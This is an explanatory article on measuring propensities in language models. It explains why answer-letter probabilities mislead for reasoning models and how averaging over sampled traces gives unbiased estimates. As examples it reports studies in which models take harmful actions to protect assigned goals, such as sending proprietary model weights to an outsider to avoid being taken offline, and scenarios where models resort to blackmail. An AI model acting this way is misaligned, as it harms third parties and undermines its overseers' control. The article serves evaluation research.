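# Why answer-token probabilities break down for reasoning models with long chains of thought

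## Answer-token scores and reasoning models

An answer-token score estimates how often a language model will behave in some way, using the probabilities the model assigns to candidate answers rather than answers it writes. Suppose an evaluator wants to know a model's propensity to leak a confidential file, meaning how often it would do so on a given prompt under stated sampling settings. The evaluator can describe the situation, offer "A" for leaking and "B" for declining, and look up the probability the model puts on each letter. For models that answer straight away, the score can be a fairly accurate substitute for sampling many answers and counting, and it takes little compute. Reasoning models are harder to score this way because they write a long stretch of working before they answer, and the answer depends on what that working contains.

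### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that they sum to 1. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

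The most important sampling setting is temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 1, the distribution is unchanged. Below 1, the most likely tokens become more likely and the rest less likely, until at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. A propensity is therefore only meaningful alongside its sampling settings. For example, a model that picks "A" over "B" 60% of the time at temperature 1 always picks "A" at temperature 0, and both figures are correct.

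A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a token given all the text before it. A probability of 100% has a log-probability of 0, and lower probabilities have negative ones. OpenAI's developer tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) uses gpt-4o-mini to classify newspaper headlines as Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model gave the token "Art" a log-probability of −0.028 (a probability of 97%) and "Sports" −4.28 (1.4%).

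Most answers run to more than one token. The probability of a whole answer y, given a prompt x, is a product over its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the first of two tokens has probability 0.9 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the answer has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Log-probabilities add instead, so −0.11 and −0.69 give −0.80, and exponentiating that gives 0.45. Each further token multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, so a long refusal tends to be less probable than a short one even when the two mean the same thing. Adding up the probabilities of every possible wording of a refusal is impractical. In principle, single-letter labels avoid both problems.

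### Two labels and a gap of 2

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) used prompts of this kind in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. In each prompt, they gave the model a goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful, then asked it to answer with one letter, (A) for the harmful action or (B) for a refusal.

If the logit of "A" is 2 higher than the logit of "B", then "A" is e² ≈ 7.39 times as probable as "B", because the softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same total. Renormalising over the two labels divides each label's probability by their sum, which gives 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88 for "A", the harmful action, and 0.12 for "B", the refusal. In general, the score for "A" is σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". At temperature 0.7, the gap of 2 becomes 2 / 0.7 ≈ 2.86 and the score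 rises to about 0.95.

A score from a single prompt is unreliable because the order and lettering of the options can shift it. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore average over five wordings and both orders of the options. Because σ is nonlinear, averaging the gaps and then applying σ gives a different result from averaging the scores. If one wording gives a gap of 0 and another a gap of 4, the average gap is 2, which corresponds to a score of 0.88. But the two scores are 0.50 and 0.98, and their average is 0.74, which is the model's average behaviour across the two wordings.

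Renormalising also discards the probability of every token other than "A" and "B". Suppose one model puts 0.88 on "A" and 0.12 on "B", and another puts 0.0088 on "A", 0.0012 on "B", and the remaining 99% on tokens that begin some other kind of response. Both get the same score, even though the first model chooses between the options and the second will nearly always do something else, perhaps ask a question or object to the choice.

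A two-label score always sets the share of other responses to zero, and how much this matters depends on how common those responses are. Jaipersaud and Creager also sampled open-ended responses from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and had a second model sort them into harmful action, refusal, and neither. When the whole situation fitted in one prompt and the model described its next step in a sentence, about 8% of responses were neither. In a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the facts in messages before it could act, 84% of runs were neither, and only 2.8% ended in the harmful action. The mailbox is a harder task, not just another way of measuring the same one, so the comparison doesn't measure the error in any particular answer-token score. It does show that the third category can be most of the data.

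### The appeal of the shortcut

Answer-token scores are attractive partly because they are easy to obtain. A single forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the prompt, yields the score, and no judge is needed because the answer is a letter. Estimating a propensity of 0.88 from 100 sampled responses leaves a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the responses have to be read, usually by a judge model that makes mistakes of its own. Jaipersaud and Creager report that when one of the researchers checked 30 of the judge's labels from the mailbox-style runs, the researcher and the judge agreed on 25.

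The score is also graded, where a single sample gives only a yes or a no. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out what that is worth. Suppose an evaluation has n questions, and x is the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here Var(x) is the variance from the choice of questions in the evaluation, and E[σ²] is the variance from sampling the answers (this σ² is unrelated to the curve above). If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Reading x directly from the token probabilities removes the second part and cuts the total variance by two-thirds. Sampling each question twice cuts it by one-third, sampling six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no amount of resampling can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also warns against lowering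 the temperature to reduce the noise. In the same example, setting the temperature to 0 triples Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4, because it rounds every x to 0 or 1.

Log-probabilities also let evaluators measure rare answers. For another headline in OpenAI's tutorial, the second most likely token had a log-probability of −18.75, or about 7 in a billion. An evaluator would need about 140 million samples to expect to see that token once, but can read its log-probability after one pass. This is a large part of why log-probabilities interest safety researchers, who may be concerned about behaviour that hardly ever shows up in testing.

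### Early uses

Much of the practice took shape in 2023, and it began outside safety research. Hu and Levy (2023) studied grammar in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To find out whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask the model which is more likely to come next. Across four sets of experiments, comparing the probabilities generally did as well as asking or better, and the two methods often disagreed. The result supports using probabilities to measure what a model has learned about language, but the study didn't cover opinions or conduct.

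Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, applied the method to opinions. They asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of the American public. For each question they read the log-probabilities of the answer letters at the next token, exponentiated them, and renormalised, ignoring every other completion. Many questions included refusal as a lettered option, which they left out of the distribution and reported separately. This gave them a distribution of opinion for each model that they could compare with the distribution among real respondents. One of the newer models, text-davinci-003, put more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, while actual Americans were divided. A single sampled answer per question could not have shown how concentrated the model's distribution was.

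The closest precedent for moral beliefs is *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), in which Scherrer, Shi and colleagues surveyed 28 models on 1,367 moral scenarios, about half of them ambiguous. They defined "action likelihood" as the total probability of all token sequences that express a given action, a more careful target than the probability of one letter. They estimated it by counting sampled answers, because the sum has far too many terms to compute and several companies' interfaces gave no token probabilities.

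For models that answer directly, the shortcut sometimes agrees very well with counting. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a study of how models imitate people of different backgrounds, checked this on the multiple-choice Pew questions with one fairly small model, OLMo-7B. The model answered each question 100 times in free text, and the resulting distribution was close to the one from the log-probabilities, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.034 (a measure of how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other). Jaipersaud and Creager found a similarly tight link between an answer letter and the action that follows it. They inserted one answer letter or the other into the transcript and then asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to act through a tool. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful letter and about 3% of the time after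 the refusal letter.

### What a reasoning model writes

A reasoning model is trained to write a long reasoning trace before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the output format of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first such model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model writes an opening "think" tag, the reasoning trace, a closing tag, and then the answer. Training rewarded correct final answers and correct use of the tags, with equal weight, and did not score the content of the trace.

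The traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the training runs allowed responses of up to 65,536 tokens. Over the same training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also revisits earlier steps in its traces. In one that DeepSeek printed, it breaks off partway through an algebra problem with "Wait, wait" and starts to re-evaluate its steps.

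Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write the trace as z and the answer as y, and split the probability of the whole output into two factors:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability of writing that particular trace, and the second is the probability of the answer with that trace in the context. The first factor is the product of the trace's token probabilities, so it is tiny for any trace of realistic length. For example, a thousand-token trace with a geometric mean probability of 0.9 per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Two samples from the same prompt will almost never share a trace, and the answer's probability can differ between traces. The same prompt with no trace gives another answer probability, which Zhou and colleagues distinguish from the one that takes the possible traces into account.

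The layout varies more in practice than this suggests, and a scorer has to know where the answer starts. In the default templates that *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes, the prompt already contains the opening delimiter, so the first token the model generates belongs to the trace. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reason by default but also have a mode without reasoning, for which the developer puts an empty thinking block before the answer, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has no think tags. It writes its reasoning in an "analysis" channel and its answer in a "final" one, as *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) explains.

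Mistakes in separating the reasoning trace from the answer can go unnoticed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), gpt-oss-20B opened an analysis channel in all 1,000 responses for which the researchers had turned reasoning off. Their code separated the trace from the answer only when they had asked for reasoning, so every score in the supposedly direct mode was based on the trace and answer combined.

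Scoring the right position takes careful programming. A harder requirement is that the choice between answers is still open at that position and unaffected by anything the model has already written. Miller makes this condition explicit. He replaces sampling with token probabilities when the prompt gets the model to answer in its first token, and recommends sampling several responses when the answer needs a chain of thought. The shortcut assumes that the model decides at the scored position, as it does with a direct-answer prompt. In a reasoning model, the first position holds a delimiter or the opening word of a trace, and the answer letter comes perhaps thousands of tokens later, when the trace may already have settled the answer.

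## Why the first token stops standing for the answer

A first-token score reads the answer at the first position of the model's response. Suppose "A" stands for a harmful action and "B" for refusing it. The response can start with "A", with "B", or with some other token, so at temperature 1 the probability that it ends in the harmful action is a sum over those cases:

P(harm | x) = p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_O q_O

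Here p_A, p_B and p_O are the probabilities that the response starts with "A", "B" or anything else, and each q is the probability that a response with that start ends in the harmful action. The score uses only p_A / (p_A + p_B), which equals the true probability of the harmful action when q_A is 1, q_B is 0 and p_O is 0.

In practice, this means that a first-token score is valid under three conditions:

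- The answer begins at the scored position, so that "A" there is the label and not the first word of a sentence such as "A hospital would…"
- The labels hold nearly all the probability.
- Nothing the model writes afterwards reverses the choice.

Small violations cause only small errors in the score. If "A" always leads to harm and "B" never does, the true probability differs from the score s by p_O(q_O − s), which can't be larger than p_O. The score is therefore off by at most 2 percentage points when the labels have 98% of the probability, but it could be off by almost any amount when they have almost none.

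### Chat models that don't start with the letter

These conditions were already failing before reasoning models became common. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 Pew survey questions about public issues. They checked whether the option letter that had the highest log-probability at the first token matched the option the model chose in its full written response. They asked each question ten times with the options shuffled, and trained a classifier to extract the choice from the text, with 99% accuracy on test responses.

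The first-token answer often differed from the answer in the text. Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for the smallest (7 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). The Mistral models generally did better. Mismatches occurred on exam questions as well as opinion questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the smallest Llama 2 model had a mismatch rate of 51.4% even though the prompt asked for a single letter. Judging that model by its first token also understated its accuracy, giving 34.9% compared with 41.0% when judged by its text.

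Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, either by picking the "Refused" option or by declining in prose. It also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, yet first-token scoring still produces a top-scoring letter for each of them. This matters for safety evaluations because their questions cover the kind of conduct that models tend to refuse to discuss. But a considerable share of the mismatches had nothing to do with safety. For example, some responses began with a pleasantry such as "Sure".

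For five of the six models, the mismatch rate fell when Wang and colleagues asked the model to start with a single letter instead of asking for one of the options. Showing the model an example answer backfired. When the example read "Answer: C", the first-token method picked "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1% under the instruction to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly, so the example had changed its first token far more than its choice of answer.

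Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tried reading the probabilities at the position where the letter actually appears. Llama 2 models always began with a space token and Gemma-7B, a small Google model, usually began with "Answer:", so they also read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. The scores became slightly more robust but remained less robust than the text answers. Gemma's first-token accuracy on MMLU was 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while its text answers scored 50.8%.

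They also measured how much each kind of answer changed when they shuffled the options, using entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes. For Gemma, entropy was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for text answers. For Mistral-7B, which had a mismatch rate of only 10.2%, it was 0.52 for both. The shortcut worked about as well as reading the text when the model started with the letter, as the shortcut requires.

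### A prompt where the letter predicts the action

All of these models are old, and the larger ones followed the format better. The mismatch may therefore just be a symptom of weak instruction-following, and a capable model with a careful prompt might avoid it. Jaipersaud and Creager provide the best evidence for this view.

Their forced-choice prompts to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct end with the words "Final answer:", which fixes where the answer letter goes. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the harms from sending out an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch. After the model gives its letter, they ask it in a second message to call one of two tools, one to carry out the harm and the other to decline it, and tell it that it may act on its earlier answer or reconsider.

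Ten versions of each prompt and five responses to each version gave 12,600 responses. In three of every five, the model sampled the letter from its own distribution. In the other two, the researchers inserted "A" in one and "B" in the other. Inserting the letter let them measure q_A and q_B directly, even for a letter the model would almost never choose.

The inserted letters gave the rates of harmful action mentioned earlier, about 98% after the harmful letter and 3% after the refusal letter. The exact figures, 98.1% and 3.4%, are fitted values that adjust for wording and order. The raw counts were 2,483 and 71 out of 2,520 each. With only two labels allowed, the sum at the start of this section reduces to a straight line:

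P(harm) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × p_A

A score of 0.50 therefore corresponds to a predicted harmful-action rate of about 51%. Letting the two rates vary between conflicts hardly improved the predictions. In this setting the letter is nearly as informative as the action, but most of the conflicts were easy to predict, since the model's harmful-choice probability was near 0 for 62 of them and near 1 for 135. The model was divided on the other 55.

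The setup also gives the model little opportunity to change its choice. The letter is already in the transcript when the model acts, the tools offer the same two options again, and the model has to reply with a tool call and no explanation. Most importantly, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is not a reasoning model and doesn't write a long trace. The experiment supports using first-token scores for a model that answers directly in a tight format, but it doesn't test whether a choice would stay the same after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

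### The same conflict in other formats

Even for this model, agreement did not hold when the response format changed. Jaipersaud and Creager turned 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond. The average probability of the harmful action was 0.375 in a forced choice, 0.478 when the model described its next step in a sentence, and 0.738 when it had to make a tool call.

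To find out where such differences come from, they split the harmful-action rate into two factors:

P(harm) = P(resolves the conflict) × P(harm | resolves the conflict)

A response resolves the conflict if it is either a harmful action or a refusal, so escalating to a human, for example, doesn't count. The split matters because models with the same low harmful-action rate can be very different. One model might always resolve the conflict and choose harm 5% of the time. Another might resolve it only 10% of the time but choose harm in half of those cases, which also gives a rate of 5%. The second model is much more worrying if it later gets better at the task.

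The table shows both factors for the three formats and for three simulated mailboxes built from the same 94 conflicts. The factors in the last two rows follow from the differences Jaipersaud and Creager report between the mailboxes.

| Format | Resolves the conflict | Harmful, if resolved | Harmful-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two letters | 1 by construction | 0.375 | 0.375 |
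| One sentence of free text | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
| One tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |
| Mailbox, harmful action stated | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 |
| Mailbox, harmful action to be inferred | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 |
| Mailbox, facts to be found as well | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 |

A forced choice rules out every response except harm and refusal, so its score is best compared with the middle column of figures. They still differ, at 0.375 for the forced choice, 0.521 in free text and 0.849 with a tool. The model's split between harm and refusal therefore also changes across the three settings, and the gap isn't only due to the score ignoring other responses.

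The difference was large in one conflict, where the model's goal was to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes and the harm was transferring proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. In the original short prompt, the probability of the letter for the harmful option averaged 0.84. Inside the fictional scenario, it was below 0.001 in all ten versions of the prompt. But when the model had to respond to the same scenario with a sentence or a tool call, it chose the harmful action in all ten sentences and all ten tool calls.

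Part of this may be due to the wording rather than the format. The lettered question describes the action as a transfer to "an unauthorized outside party". In free text, the model proposed sending "the Orion checkpoint bundle" to an accreditation panel. The scenario says that no external reviewer may receive the bundle, but the model has to apply that rule itself. Either way, a score below 0.001 would have been badly misleading about what the model does when nobody spells out the choice. Even a first-token score that meets all three conditions measures only how the model answers the lettered question.

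### What a reasoning model writes first

A reasoning model's first token is the start of its trace. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled traces from three small models that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its R1 model. Between 92% and 97% of traces on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, opened with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", as did almost all traces on harder maths, coding and logic problems. The logic prompts are the most relevant to scoring because they told the model to answer with exactly one word: True, False or Unknown. Every sampled trace still opened with one of the same four words. That instruction would put a direct-answer model's choice in the first token, but a reasoning model gives its one-word answer after the trace.

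These counts come from only three models, all in the same family, and the sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens, so a word that never appeared could still have had a small probability. But an evaluator who looked up "True" and "False" at this position would be comparing two words that these models practically never use there.

The first word can affect what follows. Liu and colleagues took existing traces, changed only the first word, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. For the smallest model on GSM8K, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the average remaining length from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The first word could matter much more on harder maths. When they changed "To" or "First" to "Okay" in the 8-billion-parameter model's traces and kept the next 49 tokens, the remaining length grew from 337 tokens to 2,272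 and accuracy rose from 58.6% to 78.1%.

So the opener can change the final answer by changing how long the model works on it. This doesn't make the first-token score reliable, because that score ignores "Okay" and "To" and compares the probabilities of "A" and "B".

A confident first token also doesn't imply a confident answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced models to start with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and then finish as usual. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its top first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 0.0000003. It got 96.66% of problems right when it started with the top token and 96.63% when it started with the twentieth. The largest drop among the nine combinations of model and dataset was 6.3 percentage points, for Qwen3.6-27B.

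Thinking appears to have been turned off in these tests. Kim and No list an empty thinking block before Qwen3.6-27B's response, and for Gemma they list only the marker that opens the model's turn. The results therefore describe worked solutions in ordinary responses, not the openings of reasoning traces. They show that the first token can depend on phrasing whenever a model works through a problem before answering, whether or not it does so in a reasoning trace.

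Further training seems to weaken the link between the opener and the accuracy of the answer. The base version of the same Gemma model, which hasn't had instruction tuning, spread its probability more widely over openers, and its accuracy fell from 70.01% after the top opener to 55.30% after the twentieth. The instruction-tuned version had a far stronger preference among openers, but its accuracy was nearly the same whichever one it used. The comparison doesn't show which stage of training caused the change.

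### Renormalising two tiny probabilities

Renormalising hides how small the label probabilities are, so a first-token score on a reasoning model doesn't look broken. If "A" has a probability of 3 in 10 million and "B" has 1 in 10 million, the score for "A" is 0.75.

What gives such a score away is how easily it moves. If p_A rises by a small amount δ while p_B stays the same, the score rises by about

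δ × p_B / (p_A + p_B)²

The multiplier is 0.5 when both labels have a probability of 0.5, and 2.5 million when both have a probability of 1 in 10 million. In the second case, raising p_A from 1 to 3 in 10 million moves the score from 0.50 to 0.75 without noticeably changing the model's behaviour. An evaluator would have to sample about 5 million responses to expect one extra response starting with "A".

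Probabilities this small are realistic. In Kim and No's tests, Gemma's twentieth most likely first token had an average probability of about 3 in 10 million. The tests used maths problems without answer letters, so the figure only indicates the scale, but a letter ranked below twentieth in a similar distribution would have at most about that probability.

The ratio between the two labels' probabilities may have nothing to do with the choice. "A" might get more probability because it is an English word that can start a sentence, which "B" seldom does. Neither label belongs at the start of a trace, so training probably gave the model little reason to rank them there according to what the options say. Small changes to the prompt could then shift the ratio for reasons that are also unrelated to the choice.

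Evaluators usually average over both orders of the options, but this can hide the problem. Suppose the letter "A" gets a score of 0.9 whatever it stands for. The harmful action then scores 0.9 as option A and 0.1 as option B, for an average of 0.5. Averaging correctly removes the preference for a letter, but the scores contained no other information. An evaluator could easily mistake the 0.5 for evidence that the model is evenly split between harming and refusing.

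A simple safeguard is to report p_A + p_B next to every score. If the sum is close to 1, the model is very likely to produce one of the labels at that position. If it is 2 in 10 million, the error bound from the start of this section is 99.99998 percentage points, and the score should be thrown out.

### How often the working changes the choice

Even if a model revealed a leaning towards "A" or "B" at the start of its response, the score would be wrong if the trace later reversed that leaning. Several findings suggest that reversals are less common than the length of the traces might imply.

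*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compared the answers models gave when made to answer after their first reasoning step with the answers they reached at the end. When the early answer was wrong, the final one was usually wrong too. Safety decisions can also be stable. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), between 70% and 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set, kept the same majority label (comply or refuse) whether thinking was on or off.

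This supports using early measurements to save compute, but it isn't enough to justify the first-token score. A first reasoning step often includes a good part of the solution, so it is much more informative than a single opening word. Up to 30% of the safety prompts also changed label, and the changes didn't cancel out. Thinking tended to push three of the four models towards complying too often and the fourth, gpt-oss-20B, towards refusing too often. A majority label also misses smaller shifts. A model that goes from refusing 90% of the time to refusing 60% of the time keeps its label, even though it now complies four times as often.

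On reasoning benchmarks, models often take much longer to reach their answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) collected trial answers at each step of five models' traces and looked for the first one that matched the final answer. For most of the models, the median position of this first match was between 40% and 60% of the way through the trace. The answer may settle even later, because a model can reach an answer, abandon it and return to it.

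An evaluator who still wants to use token probabilities can force the trace to be empty, so that the answer comes first, or let the model finish a trace and then read the probabilities of the answer letters. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, might also detect an early leaning that the letter probabilities don't show. These methods measure different things, and none necessarily matches how often the model would give each answer when reasoning normally.

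## Three different probabilities of the same answer

For a model that reasons before it answers, "the probability of the harmful answer" could mean three different things. Let x be the prompt, z a complete reasoning trace, and a the answer of interest, which is the harmful one in the examples below.

The no-thinking probability is the probability of a when the evaluator leaves out the trace or forces it to be empty (∅):

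p(a | x, ∅)

It describes how the model would answer if it had to respond without reasoning. The trace-conditional probability is the probability of a after one particular completed trace:

p(a | x, z)

It describes how the model would answer after writing that trace, and it has a separate value for every trace the model could write. The marginal probability is the average of those values, weighting each trace by how likely the model is to write it:

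P(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

Only the marginal probability is the model's propensity to answer a. If we run the model on x many times, a share p(z | x) of the responses will contain trace z, and a share p(a | x, z) of those will end in a. Multiplying these shares and summing over all traces gives the share of all responses that end in a, which is the marginal probability. The no-thinking and trace-conditional probabilities hold the reasoning fixed, but a model in normal use writes a new trace each time.

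### Why the marginal needs its own symbol

In probability theory, leaving z out of P(a | x) normally means averaging over z. A language model given x instead returns the probability that the text of a comes immediately after the text of x, with no reasoning in between.

Some researchers therefore use two symbols. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) uses ℙ(y | x) for the marginal and P_LM(y | x) for the result of "directly querying the LM". Zhou and colleagues' work on variational reasoning uses P for the marginal and π for the "non-thinking probability".

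The no-thinking probability is only weakly related to the marginal. The empty trace is one of the traces in the sum, so the no-thinking probability contributes to the marginal with weight p(∅ | x). If the model almost always reasons, that weight is near zero, and the no-thinking probability could be 0.01 or 0.99 without noticeably changing the marginal.

An empty trace, in which the reasoning is already over, is also easy to confuse with a trace that hasn't started yet. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of each answer after the first k tokens of a trace, averaged over every way the model might continue. This probability is the marginal before the first token, when all the reasoning is still to come, and the trace-conditional probability after the last token.

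An answer's probability given a trace can be far from its marginal probability without any inconsistency. At each step, the answer's probability can rise or fall depending on which token the model draws, but its average over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, equals its current value. The trace-conditional probabilities therefore average out to the marginal, even if none of them is close to it.

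### A prompt with two kinds of trace

Suppose that in nine traces out of ten the model decides against leaking a file, after which the harmful answer has a probability of 0.001. In the remaining one out of ten, it decides that leaking is justified, and the harmful answer has a probability of 0.99. The marginal is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0999

or about 0.10. An evaluator who samples one trace and reads the answer's probability will get 0.001 or 0.99, and both are a long way from the propensity. The less common kind of trace accounts for 99% of the harmful answers.

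Another model might give the harmful answer a probability of 0.10 after every trace. Its marginal probability is also 0.10, but a single trace is enough to find it. The reasoning makes no difference to the choice, which depends entirely on the random draw of the answer token. Both models leak the file in about one run out of ten, so an evaluator who only counts answers can't tell them apart. The trace-conditional probabilities are worth recording because they show this difference, even though no single one is the propensity.

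Real models can be divided in this way on an ordinary decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, running each prompt 100 times. On the eight prompts they selected because the answers varied, the model answered yes 46.3% of the time on average. They then restarted the model from different sentences in its traces to find out what influenced the decision. Some sentences, such as those describing the candidate as overqualified, made a "no" more likely. So at least some of the variation arose during the reasoning, not when the final answer was sampled. These prompts aren't typical, but they show why one trace can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour.

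### Two unbiased estimators

The sum over traces has far too many terms to compute, so an evaluator has to sample. Running the model n times on the same prompt gives traces z₁, …, zₙ and answers y₁, …, yₙ. The sampled rate is the share of the answers equal to a:

R = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = a]

Here 1[yᵢ = a] is 1 if the i-th answer is a, and 0 otherwise. The alternative is to keep the traces, ignore the sampled answers, and average the probability of a after each trace:

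M = (1/n) × Σᵢ p(a | x, zᵢ)

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their results would average out to P(a | x) over many repetitions of the whole procedure. For a given trace, the expected value of 1[y = a] is p(a | x, z), because that is how often the model gives a after that trace. The average of p(a | x, z) over traces is, by definition, the marginal P(a | x). M computes p(a | x, z) exactly for each trace, while R estimates it from one sampled answer.

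*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) bases its training method, VeriFree, on this identity. The usual approach is to sample an answer and reward the model if that answer is correct. VeriFree instead rewards a trace with the probability that the correct answer follows it. When only one answer string counts as correct, the two rewards have the same expected value.

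Replacing a random draw with its expected value can't increase the variance, a result known as Rao-Blackwellisation. The VeriFree paper proves it for the gradients used in training, but the same argument applies to the probability itself. Let p stand for p(a | x, z), which varies between traces, and P for the marginal. The law of total variance splits the variance of one sampled answer into two parts:

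Var(1[y = a]) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The left-hand side equals P(1 − P). On the right, E[p(1 − p)] is the variance from sampling the answer after the trace, and Var(p) is the variance from sampling the trace. M doesn't require sampling an answer, so its variance per trace is only Var(p), which is lower by E[p(1 − p)]. For n traces, each of these variances is divided by n. Miller made the same split for the questions in an evaluation, and here it applies to traces for one question.

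The saving is large when p is in the middle of its range and vanishes under saturation, when every p is very near 0 or 1. In the example with two kinds of trace,

E[p(1 − p)] = 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0019

while the total variance is 0.0999 × 0.9001 ≈ 0.0899. Reading the probabilities therefore removes about 2% of the variance. With 100 traces, the standard error falls from 3.00 to 2.97 percentage points, the same improvement as sampling two more traces. If every trace gives 0.10, on the other hand, Var(p) is zero, the saving is 100%, and one trace gives the exact answer.

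In the extreme case, the trace fully determines the answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) sets the probability of an answer given a trace to a function of the two that doesn't depend on the model's parameters. If that function only takes the values 0 and 1, R and M are equal for every set of traces.

This largely removes the shortcut's advantage for rare behaviour. If every trace gave the harmful answer a probability of one in a million, an evaluator could measure that from a single trace. But if one trace in a million made the harmful answer nearly certain and the rest made it nearly impossible, the evaluator would first have to sample one of the rare traces. Even in the one-in-ten example, there is a 35% chance that ten traces are all of the common kind. M is then exactly 0.001, which looks precise because all ten readings agree but is about a hundred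 times too low.

### Applying the estimators correctly

Both estimators need traces sampled from the model's own distribution on the prompt in question. Macar and colleagues also studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and for each model they started from 20 traces that ended in blackmail. That suits their aim of finding which reasoning steps lead to blackmail, but averaging over such traces would greatly overstate how likely the model is to blackmail. In the worked example, keeping only the traces that ended in the harmful answer would raise the average from 0.10 to 0.98.

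Borrowing traces from another prompt causes a similar problem. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model exam questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and picked traces in which it chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied increasingly long portions of these traces into the same prompts without the hint. The model generally gave the hinted answer more often as the copied portion got longer. An evaluator who used these traces to score answers to the prompt without the hint would also measure the hint's effect.

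A model may not respond to handwritten reasoning as it does to its own. In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, inserting handwritten sentences that discouraged the behaviour had relatively small effects. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at the same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

Responses without a usable answer also have to count toward the total. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues put unparsable answers in their own category, so the estimated probabilities still sum to 1. Dropping those responses would have the same drawback as renormalising over two labels.

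When an answer has more than one token, the evaluator should compute M by multiplying the token probabilities within each trace and then averaging the products. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and both have a probability of 0.9 after one trace and 0.1 after another, equally likely trace. The products are 0.81 and 0.01, so M is 0.41. Averaging each token's probability across traces first would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is too low because it treats the tokens as independent, when both are likely after one trace and unlikely after the other.

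The answer also has to join the trace at the right token boundary. VeriFree (Zhou et al.) ends the trace just before the last character of the tag that opens the answer. That character can merge with the text after it into a single token, so inserting a new answer after the whole tag could produce a token sequence that the model wouldn't have written.

If many strings count as the same behaviour, sampling can be better than reading probabilities. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues compare two ways to estimate the total probability q of N acceptable strings after a given trace. One picks an acceptable string at random, reads its probability and multiplies by N. The other samples an answer and checks whether it is acceptable. Their worst-case variances are:

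- reading one string's probability: (N − 1) × q²
- sampling one answer: q × (1 − q)

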